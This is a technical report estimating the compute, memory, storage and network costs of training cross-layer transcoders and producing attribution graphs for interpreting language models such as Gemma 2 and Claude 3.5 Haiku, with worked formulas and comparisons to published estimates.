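# The compute cost of cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

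## What cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs are

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a neural network that researchers train to imitate part of a language model in a form people can read. An attribution graph is a diagram, made using a CLT, that shows which of the model's internal features contributed to one output for one prompt and how those features affected each other. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in its present form in March 2025. Training the transcoder and producing each graph both require compute, and the amount for each depends on how the method's components are connected.

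### Layers, neurons and features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. This running vector is the token's residual stream, and d is the width of the model. A stack of layers then updates it. In each layer, attention brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. In symbols, for one token at layer $\ell$:

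$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \text{attention}^{\ell}, \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell})$$

Each part only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This lets researchers ask how much each contribution mattered. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token it could output next.

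An MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. Reading a model neuron by neuron is hard because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that neurons' activations are also often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is really firing. The common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

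Researchers get around this by training a second, much wider network on the model's activity, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of its units, called features, at zero on any given token. Hanna and colleagues note that there are often at least 32 times as many features as numbers in the vector they read. When only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. For instance, one feature in the small model GPT-2 responds mainly to pieces of Polish surnames. People or another language model label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the labels are rough.

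The best-known network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the same activity it reads. It gives a good inventory of what the model represents at one point, but it is hard to use for tracing a computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why. An autoencoder feature is usually a dense mixture of neurons, so following the path from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it means accounting for a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The result also holds only for the input tested. For example, a test on one sentence may show that the Polish surname feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same.

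### From the per-layer to the cross-layer transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues trained their network on a different task: to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Earlier work had proposed the idea without exploring it. The result is a per-layer transcoder (PLT):

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input and $z$ lists the activity of every feature. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ decide how active each feature is, and the decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ turn that activity into a predicted MLP output. Training minimises

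$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the real output. The second adds up the activities, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for using features.

The gain for tracing is large. Since the transcoder takes the place of the whole MLP, no neurons stand between one feature and the next. On the same token, an earlier feature $i$ contributes to a later feature $j$ through the residual stream by

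$$z_i \,(f_{\text{dec},i} \cdot f_{\text{enc},j})$$

that is, its activity times the match between its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The match is a fixed property of the two features, and only the activity changes with the input. Readability does not seem to suffer. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind from a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found 41 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 for a sparse autoencoder. The sample is small and they were their own judges, but nothing in it points to a loss.

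A concept that appears early in the network often stays in the residual stream for many layers, and PLTs represent it again at each one because every layer has its own dictionary. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) gave a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third and all three persist. Separate dictionaries would describe this with 13 features and many causal links, most of which only show a feature causing itself one layer later, although three features would be enough. To avoid this duplication, they proposed the crosscoder, a sparse network that reads from and writes to several layers at once. One variant they tried in preliminary experiments was the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They warned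 that its description may differ from what the model really does because it skips the intermediate steps.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the full method on this variant. The encoder is much like that of a PLT. At each layer $\ell$ the feature activities are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets to zero everything below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoder is where the design departs from a PLT. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ draws on the features of that layer and of every layer before it:

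$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) prints this sum over only the earlier layers, whereas Anthropic's version also includes the layer itself. In Anthropic's version, a feature that reads at layer 3 of an 18-layer CLT has one encoder vector and sixteen decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18. Most of the extra compute needed to train a CLT rather than a PLT goes to those additional decoders.

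The training loss again has two parts, now summed over all $L$ layers. With $y^{\ell}$ for the real MLP output and $N$ features per layer, they are

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first is the reconstruction error. In the second, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of one feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $c$ is a constant that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises quickly from zero and levels off at one, so a clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty whether its activity is moderate or very high. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. Multiplying by the size of the decoder prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking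 the activities and enlarging the decoders to match.

Feature activations are very sparse. In the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, an average of 235 of the 30 million features were active per token, summed over all layers.

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's predictions. This is a demanding test of a transcoder because each layer reads a residual stream already altered by the errors of earlier layers, so the errors compound. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how well a transcoder reproduces an MLP's true output, from replacement, which is how well the substituted model behaves as a whole. In a replacement test on Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the replacement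 model built from the best CLT chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but a replacement model that agrees half the time still cannot be trusted to explain a particular output.

They therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record what happens inside, and make three changes to the replacement model:

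- They freeze the attention patterns, so that each attention head takes the same share of information from each earlier token as it did in the original run.
- They freeze the normalization denominators. A transformer rescales the stream before each part reads it, dividing by a number that itself depends on the stream; here that number keeps its recorded value.
- At every layer and token they add back the error, the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction.

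With the errors restored, every internal value and every output matches the original exactly. The freezing also makes the effects between features linear. For example, what a source feature at layer 3 writes at layers 3 to 9 reaches a target feature at layer 10 either along the residual stream, which only adds, or through attention heads that now multiply by fixed numbers. Doubling the source's activity would therefore double its contribution. If the source has an activity of 2 and the combined match between its decoder vectors and the target's encoder is 0.4, it contributes 0.8, regardless of the other features' activity. The target's total input is the sum of such contributions, and the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether the target becomes active.

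These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the most likely outputs and the errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the errors. The graph therefore explains less of an output when more of the influence on it starts at error nodes. The usual measure of this is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced to the input tokens through features rather than error nodes.

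The local model's exact match on one prompt is weaker evidence than it may seem, because adding the errors back guarantees the match. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" once and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention went there because "Aunt" came just before it.

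### One graph: Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard small example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

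The full graph is too crowded to read, so the researchers pruned it to its most influential parts and grouped features with similar meanings by hand into "supernodes". In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital. Both chains feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the output "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that does not depend on the intermediate Texas step. The model therefore uses both the two-step route and something closer to memory.

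All of this describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently. To check, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. In the most persuasive test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a second prompt, which had Oakland in place of Dallas, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

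Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations, reported in August 2025 that Google's much weaker Gemma-2 2B also goes through Texas features on a similar prompt, again with shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. But the Dallas example was chosen from the successes, and the companion paper reports that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. A graph also traces a single run, so this one shows how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin but not how it stores state capitals in general.

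### The two bills

The CLT is trained once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues say this takes significant compute up front, but that later use spreads it out and the clearer graphs justify it. Each prompt then needs its own graph, even if only the wording changes slightly. The Dallas study, for example, needed a second graph for Oakland. Building a graph takes a backward pass (a run through the model in reverse, which computes how one quantity depends on earlier ones) for each feature or output whose causes the researcher wants, so the compute grows with the number of active features.

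This report measures the compute for both transcoders and attribution graphs in FLOPs and H100-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and it measures the work regardless of the machine. An H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure applies only when the data has a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip (which is different from the sparse features of a transcoder). For ordinary work, the maximum is about half as high, close to $10^{15}$ FLOPs a second or $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ an hour.

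Real programs run below a chip's peak speed because the chip is sometimes idle while data arrives. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens takes $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, or roughly 210 H100-hours if training runs at half the peak speed, as they assume.

People can use a CLT that someone else has trained. Hanna and colleagues designed their open-source library to load transcoders trained by others, and the public website Neuronpedia lets people make attribution graphs in a browser. By August 2025, its visitors had generated more than 7,000 graphs without having to train a transcoder.

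## How training cost grows with depth, width, features and tokens

The compute needed to train a CLT is roughly six times the number of its weights times the number of tokens it trains on. The weights follow from the architecture, so researchers can estimate the cost of a run before they start it. They need four numbers: the total number of features $N$, the width $d$ and number of layers $L$ of the model under study, and the number of training tokens $T$. (In the sparsity loss above, $N$ stood for the features of one layer. From here on it stands for all the features in the CLT.)

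### Counting the weights

Every feature has one encoder vector of length $d$, so the encoder has $Nd$ weights. A feature at layer $\ell$ has $L-\ell+1$ decoder vectors, from $L$ at the first layer down to one at the last. If every layer has equally many features, the average is $(L+1)/2$, and the total is

$$P = Nd + Nd\,\frac{L+1}{2} = Nd\,\frac{L+3}{2}$$

A CLT also has a few smaller parameters, such as the JumpReLU threshold of each feature, but they are too few to matter.

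In a model with 26 layers, a feature has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, so the decoders hold 93% of the weights. The number of decoder vectors ranges from 26 for a feature at the first layer to one for a feature at the last.

A set of PLTs with the same $N$ features has $2Nd$ weights, because each feature has one encoder and one decoder vector. The CLT is therefore $(L+3)/4$ times as large, or about 7 times at 26 layers and 11 times at 42. The formula does not depend on the number of neurons in the model's MLPs, because the CLT uses only the inputs and outputs of each MLP.

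### From weights to FLOPs

When a token passes through the transcoder, each weight multiplies one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two FLOPs. Training then runs the calculation backwards, and this takes two further computations of the same size: one finds how the loss depends on each weight, the other how it depends on each layer's inputs. The total is six FLOPs per weight per token:

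$$C \approx 6PT = 3NdT\,(L+3)$$

Researchers use this rule for many kinds of networks. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023) applies it in the same form to lip-reading models. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single cells, traces the convention to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who studied how language models improve with scale.

The rule leaves out the optimizer, which adjusts the weights once per batch of tokens, using perhaps a dozen operations per weight. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's release of transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, used batches of 4,096 tokens, so the forward and backward passes took nearly 25,000 FLOPs per weight for each optimizer update.

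A larger simplification is that the formula assumes dense arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies every decoder vector by its feature's activity, even though that activity is zero for nearly all features on a typical token. Sparse kernels skip these multiplications by zero and can bring the compute well below the formula's estimate.

### A test on Anthropic's two estimates

Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for both Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B, but did not show the arithmetic for either. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report, gives the depth and width of both models, so we can compare the formula with the estimates.

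| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| CLT features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| CLT weights, by the formula | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| FLOPs, by the formula | $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| FLOPs, estimate by Ameisen and colleagues | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| H100-hours in the same estimate | about 210 | about 3,844 |

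The formula gives results about 5% too high in both cases. Two refinements remove most of the gap. First, Ameisen and colleagues put the number of decoder weights at approximately $L/2$ times the number of encoder weights, slightly less than $(L+1)/2$. Second, the encoder needs only four FLOPs per weight, because its inputs are fixed recordings from the model and training doesn't need the gradient of the loss with respect to them. With both changes, the results are $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ and $7.0 \times 10^{21}$. Anthropic's researchers may not have made these exact adjustments, but their arithmetic was clearly of this kind.

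The formula also shows why the larger run takes 18 times as much compute as the smaller one. It uses 2.5 times the features and 3 times the tokens, which together multiply the compute by 7.5. The 9B model's greater width adds a factor of 1.56 and its greater depth another 1.55. Most of the increase therefore comes from choosing to train a larger dictionary on more tokens, while the model's shape directly contributes only a factor of 2.4.

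This test compares two estimates, so it is weak evidence of how long a real run takes, which also depends on how close the chips get to their peak speed. The H100-hours in the table assume half of peak speed. For their CLT on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, Draye and colleagues needed more than six times the H100-hours that the formula gives at that speed.

The estimate also covers only a single run. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study of CLT training, points out that with JumpReLU the number of active features at the end of training can't be predicted from the sparsity penalty. Reaching a chosen number takes repeated runs with different penalties, each of which uses additional compute.

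### Compared with the model's own training

A natural comparison is the compute used to pretrain the language model. *Gemma 2* gives 2.6 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens for the 2B model, and 9.2 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens for the 9B model. These counts include the embedding matrix, the table of token vectors, because Gemma 2 also uses it to compute output scores. The six-FLOP rule gives about $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs for the smaller model and $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ for the larger. On this calculation, Anthropic's CLTs would take 1.2% of the pretraining compute for the smaller model and 1.6% for the larger.

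A CLT is much larger than the model it imitates. The CLT for the 2B model has 26 times as many weights as the model, and the one for the 9B model has 44 times as many. The percentages are low only because the CLTs train on so little text, one token for every 2,000 used to train the 2B model and one for every 2,700 used to train the 9B model.

The ratio is therefore sensitive to how long the developers trained the model. According to *Gemma 2*, 500 billion tokens is ten times the compute-optimal amount for a 2B model, the amount that gives the best model for a fixed compute budget. If Google had stopped at the optimal 50 billion, pretraining would have taken about $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, and training the same CLT would have taken nearly half as many.

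However, the calculation leaves out some of the compute Google used. Google trained both models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities a larger "teacher" model assigns to each next token. If the teacher of the 9B model was the 27B model, as a remark in the technical report suggests, running it over 8 trillion tokens took another $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Including this compute would halve the CLT's share to about 0.8%.

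### Depth and width

Sources differ on how cost grows with depth because they hold different things fixed. With a fixed total number of features, the formula is linear in depth, because each feature gets more decoder vectors and nothing else changes. With a fixed number of features per layer, adding layers also adds features, so the cost grows with the square of the depth. McDougall and colleagues mean the second case when they write that FLOPs and parameter counts scale as the number of layers squared. Lindsey and colleagues, in the multi-organisation study of August 2025, also describe the decoder weights as growing quadratically.

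Researchers often set the number of features per layer. Zhuo and colleagues, for instance, trained CLTs with 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Such a CLT has one encoder matrix for each layer, and each layer has a decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer. That makes 36 encoder matrices and $36 \times 37/2 = 666$ decoder matrices, or 702 matrices of equal size, compared with 72 for a set of PLTs. A CLT for a model with twice as many layers would have 2,700 matrices, or 3.8 times as many.

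Even this assumes a fixed number of training tokens. If the number of tokens rises in proportion to the total number of features, and the number of features per layer stays fixed, the cost grows with the cube of the depth.

The method doesn't require each layer to have the same number of features, and there is evidence that layers differ in how many they need. One of the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained activated ten features in every layer. It failed to reproduce 5–12% of the MLP output in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

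*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 844 sparse autoencoders trained on all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of a wider dictionary varied between layers and tended to be smaller where activations had a higher intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. Giving every layer the same number of features is therefore a convenience, and a team could give the difficult middle layers more. That would hardly change the training cost, because a feature in the middle of the model has close to the average number of decoder vectors. Moving features from the last layers to the first would raise the cost.

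Every encoder and decoder vector has length $d$, the model's width, so doubling the width doubles the training compute. A transformer's weight count grows roughly as depth times width squared, so a CLT with a fixed number of features becomes smaller relative to the model as the model gets wider. The CLT stays the same multiple of the model's size only if the number of features grows in proportion to the width.

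Larger models probably need more features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports that autoencoders trained on larger OpenAI models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, with the number of active features per token held constant. Those autoencoders each read a single layer, and a CLT might need fewer extra features because it can share them between layers. Still, depth, width and the number of features are likely to rise together, which makes the cost grow faster than if only one of them rose.

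### Features and tokens

At a fixed number of tokens, the cost is linear in the number of features. But transcoders with more features are usually trained on more tokens, because a feature learns mostly from tokens on which it is active, and only a limited number of features are active on each token. Suppose 235 features are active on each token, as in Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Over a billion tokens, each of 2 million features is active 117,500 times on average. Doubling the features to 4 million halves that average. To keep it constant, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features, so the cost grows with the square of the number of features.

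Ameisen and colleagues increase the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of features, so the cost grows a little less than quadratically with the number of features. They call this a rough guess based on earlier experiments, not a precise scaling law. Their two Gemma estimates do not follow this rule exactly, because they allow 500 tokens per feature for the smaller model and 600 for the larger.

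Research on sparse autoencoders points to slower growth. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders of many sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet to find the best way to divide a given compute budget between features and training steps. As the budget increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, though they warn that the trend may change at higher budgets.

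Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens an autoencoder needs before its error stops falling. For an autoencoder with $N$ features, the number grew as about $N^{0.6}$ for the small model GPT-2 and $N^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Training compute would then grow as $N^{1.6}$ to $N^{1.65}$, so ten times as many features would take 40 to 45 times as much compute, instead of the 100 times needed if tokens grew in proportion to features.

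These savings can't continue forever. As Gao and colleagues point out, if tokens keep growing more slowly than features, the number of tokens each feature learns from eventually approaches zero. Under their exponent for GPT-4, multiplying the number of features in an autoencoder by ten makes each one active less than half as often during training. Features for rare concepts would be affected first, and capturing those concepts is a large part of the reason to train a bigger dictionary. No one has published a measurement of the exponent for CLTs, either. The quadratic rule is best treated as a cautious planning assumption that may overstate the compute needed for moderate increases.

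The table shows what happens to the CLT for Gemma 2 2B when one quantity doubles.

| What doubles | What stays fixed | Cost multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, from 26 to 52 layers | Total features and tokens | 1.9 |
| Depth, from 26 to 52 layers | Features per layer and tokens | 3.8 |
| Width | Everything else | 2 |
| Features | Tokens | 2 |
| Features | Tokens per feature | 4 |
| Features | Nothing: tokens grow as $N^{0.65}$ | 3.1 |

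$N$ counts all trained features, including dead ones, which no longer activate on any token. In dense training, a dead feature takes as much compute as a live one. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, 41% of features were dead at the end of a JumpReLU run, against 3% with their own method for choosing which features are active. This raises the compute per live feature by 70% and 3%, respectively. In Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, which had 34 million features, roughly 65% were dead, which nearly triples the compute per live feature.

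### Context length and the cost of collecting activations

The formula doesn't include the length of the training texts because a CLT processes each token separately. In a language model, attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so the work per token rises with the length of the text. A CLT has no attention, and any information from earlier text that affects a token is already in that token's stream. Training a CLT on a billion tokens therefore takes the same compute whether they come from a million passages of 1,000 tokens or from many more short ones.

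Researchers shuffle individual tokens so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results, while Lindsey and colleagues found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the final quality. Shuffling does not change the number of FLOPs.

Context length does affect the compute needed to collect the training data. Before training, the team has to run the language model on the training text and record the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. This takes only a forward pass, at two FLOPs per parameter per token. For Gemma 2 2B, that is 5.2 billion FLOPs per token, compared with about 400 billion to train the CLT on the same token. Over the full runs in Anthropic's estimates, collecting these activations would add 1.4% to the compute for the 2B model (about 3 H100-hours at half of peak speed) and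 0.8% for the 9B model (about 31 H100-hours).

Attention adds little to this. By the operation counts in *OCCAM*, attention in Gemma 2 2B takes at most 2 billion more FLOPs per token when the text is 8,192 tokens long, the most the model accepts. That is half a percent of the CLT's training compute. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens for all their experiments. Passages this short are more likely to limit the features than to change the compute much, because a model that has read 64 tokens cannot show how it handles something from a thousand tokens back.

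Ameisen and colleagues note that recording activations from every layer takes no more FLOPs than recording them from one, because the model computes all the layers anyway. Collecting activations adds little to the CLT's training compute, mainly because the CLT is so large. For a set of PLTs with the same 2 million features, it would add more than 9%.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that sparse autoencoders trained just as well on repeated passes over a limited set of activations, provided the set was varied enough. If the same holds for CLTs, reusing activations would mainly save storage and would reduce FLOPs by at most about one percent.

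### A larger case

The two Gemma models are small, and few published estimates cover anything larger. The formula can fill the gap for a hypothetical model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which by the usual estimate of $12Ld^2$ weights has about 64 billion parameters. Assume 10 million features and 5 billion training tokens. This is about the same number of features per layer as in Anthropic's estimate for the 9B model, and the same number of tokens per feature as in the estimate for the 2B model. Then

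$$P = 10^7 \times 8192 \times \frac{83}{2} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{12}, \qquad C = 6 \times 3.4 \times 10^{12} \times 5 \times 10^9 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{23}$$

The CLT has 3.4 trillion weights, more than 50 times as many as the model. Training it at half of peak speed takes about 57,000 H100-hours, or about two and a half days on a thousand H100s. A set of PLTs with the same features and tokens would take about 2,700 H100-hours, because the CLT is nearly 21 times as large at this depth.

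If the developers had pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens, training the CLT would take a little under 2% of the pretraining compute. That is close to the shares for the Gemma models, even though the run uses about 270 times as much compute as the one for Gemma 2 2B. A company that can afford to train such a model can also afford to train its CLT, but the run would take a university group with a single machine of eight H100s more than nine months.

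The number of features is the least certain assumption, and it strongly affects the result. Nobody knows how many a model of this size requires. With 20 million features and 10 billion tokens, training compute rises to 227,000 H100-hours, or about 178,000 if the tokens only need to grow as $N^{0.65}$. With 30 million features, as in Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and proportionally more tokens, it exceeds 500,000 H100-hours.

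Repeating full-size runs for tuning would add to each of these figures. Templeton and colleagues limited such repeats for their autoencoders by finding the best learning rate in smaller runs and extrapolating to the large ones.

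## Memory, storage and network traffic during training

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 H100-hours. A single H100 could do that much arithmetic in nine days, but the weights and optimizer state take up more than eight times its memory. The training data also needs about 240 TB of disk. These requirements can rule out a run even when a team has more than enough compute for it, and moving data between chips can slow down the runs that do fit.

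### One training step

Ameisen and colleagues spread a CLT over many chips by feature, so that each chip stores the encoder and decoder vectors of its own share of the features. A training step then has four stages:

1. Every chip receives the MLP inputs and outputs of all layers for a batch of tokens.
2. Each chip computes how active its own features are and what they contribute to the predicted MLP output at every layer.
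3. An all-reduce adds up these partial predictions and gives every chip the total.
4. Each chip compares the total with the real outputs, runs the backward pass and updates its own weights.

The chips need the all-reduce because the loss depends on the whole prediction. If the real value is 10 and two chips contribute 4 and 3, the total is 3 too low, but neither chip can compute that error from its own contribution. Once a chip has the error, it can compute the gradients for its features from their activations and vectors, so the chips never have to exchange weights.

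Only the second and fourth stages do much arithmetic. The first stage depends on storage and the network, and the third depends only on the network. A chip does no useful work while it waits for storage or the network.

### Storing the activations

For each token, the CLT needs the MLP's input and output vectors at every layer, which is $2Ld$ numbers for a model with $L$ layers and width $d$. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so one token takes 65,536 numbers, or 131 KB at 2 bytes each. A billion tokens take 131 TB, which agrees with the figure of over 130 TB in the multi-organisation study by Lindsey and colleagues. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, puts text at 2 bytes a token. The activations therefore take up more than 65,000 times as much space as the text.

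| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Hypothetical 80-layer model, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per token | 131 KB | 240 KB | 602 KB | 2.6 MB |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 5 billion |
| Total storage | 131 TB | 240 TB | 1.8 PB | 13 PB |

The number of features does not affect these totals, so a team can train CLTs of several sizes on the same stored activations. A full set of PLTs needs the same data, but a team can train PLTs one layer at a time and keep only the current layer's activations on disk. For Llama 3.2 1B, one layer's activations take up 8 TB per billion tokens.

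Numerical precision matters as much as the number of tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's release of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, stored everything at 4 bytes per number and filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, took about 110 petabytes, according to Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement.

Draye and colleagues instead store each number in 8 bits. For each chunk of data, they find the largest absolute activation in a layer, scale the others relative to it, and round them to whole numbers. A standard compression program then shrinks the result without further loss. They report that the two steps together make the data 4 to 7 times smaller than at 16 bits. Storing each number in 4 or 2 bits makes the data 7 to 12 times smaller, with larger rounding errors.

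Draye and colleagues report a reduction from about 20 TB to about 4 TB for 300 million tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the formula gives a starting size of 39 TB at 2 bytes per number. At 1 byte per number it gives almost exactly 20 TB, so their starting figure may already include the rounding, but they do not explain it. Dividing 39 TB by their reduction factor of 4 to 7 gives 6 to 10 TB, which is a safer amount to plan for.

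The 8-bit version lowered the reconstruction quality of the activations by 2–3% and affected the finished CLT's reconstruction by a similar amount. That is a small loss for a team that could not otherwise store the data. The loss probably depends on how extreme the largest activations are, because they set the size of the rounding step. If one value is a hundred times the typical size, the typical values are only about one step from zero. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens whose activations at any layer are more than 20 times the batch average. Nearly all of these tokens are the first in a text. They discard them to keep training stable, but this should also make rounding more accurate.

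### Caching or recomputing

A team can avoid most of the storage by running the language model during CLT training and discarding the activations after use. This takes little extra arithmetic, but Draye and colleagues found it significantly slower and recommend it mainly for quick experiments. One likely reason is that the two networks share the same chips. *Llama Scope* describes a procedure in which the language model fills a buffer, the autoencoders train until they have used half of it, and training then pauses while the model refills it.

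Storing activations is most worthwhile when many runs use the same data. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They trained over 2,000 autoencoders, many of which differed only in sparsity, so they needed the same activations repeatedly. They would expect recomputing to be the better choice for a single CLT run with settings known in advance, or for a team without fast disks.

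Disk speed can limit training because the data has to arrive as fast as the chips can use it. To train one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B at full speed, Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 gibibyte a second. They used shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same disk reads. *Cross-Layer Coding*, the documentation of an open-source library for training CLTs, warns that a central activation server can become a bottleneck when training runs on several machines.

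On the same chips, training a CLT requires reading stored data more slowly than training a set of PLTs, because the CLT does more arithmetic on each token. For Gemma 2 2B, with equal numbers of features, the CLT does about seven times as much arithmetic on the same data. Sixteen H100s at half of peak speed would train it on about 20,000 tokens a second, which requires reading 4.8 GB a second. A set of PLTs would require about 35 GB a second.

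The need for storage also depends on how thoroughly a team must shuffle the activations. A full shuffle can put any token in any batch, so all the activations must exist before training begins. Ameisen and colleagues found shuffling important, while Lindsey and colleagues found that it mattered little, but neither group gives numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shuffling may matter less with large batches, which would make sense because a large enough batch mixes many texts even without shuffling. A difference in batch size might therefore explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

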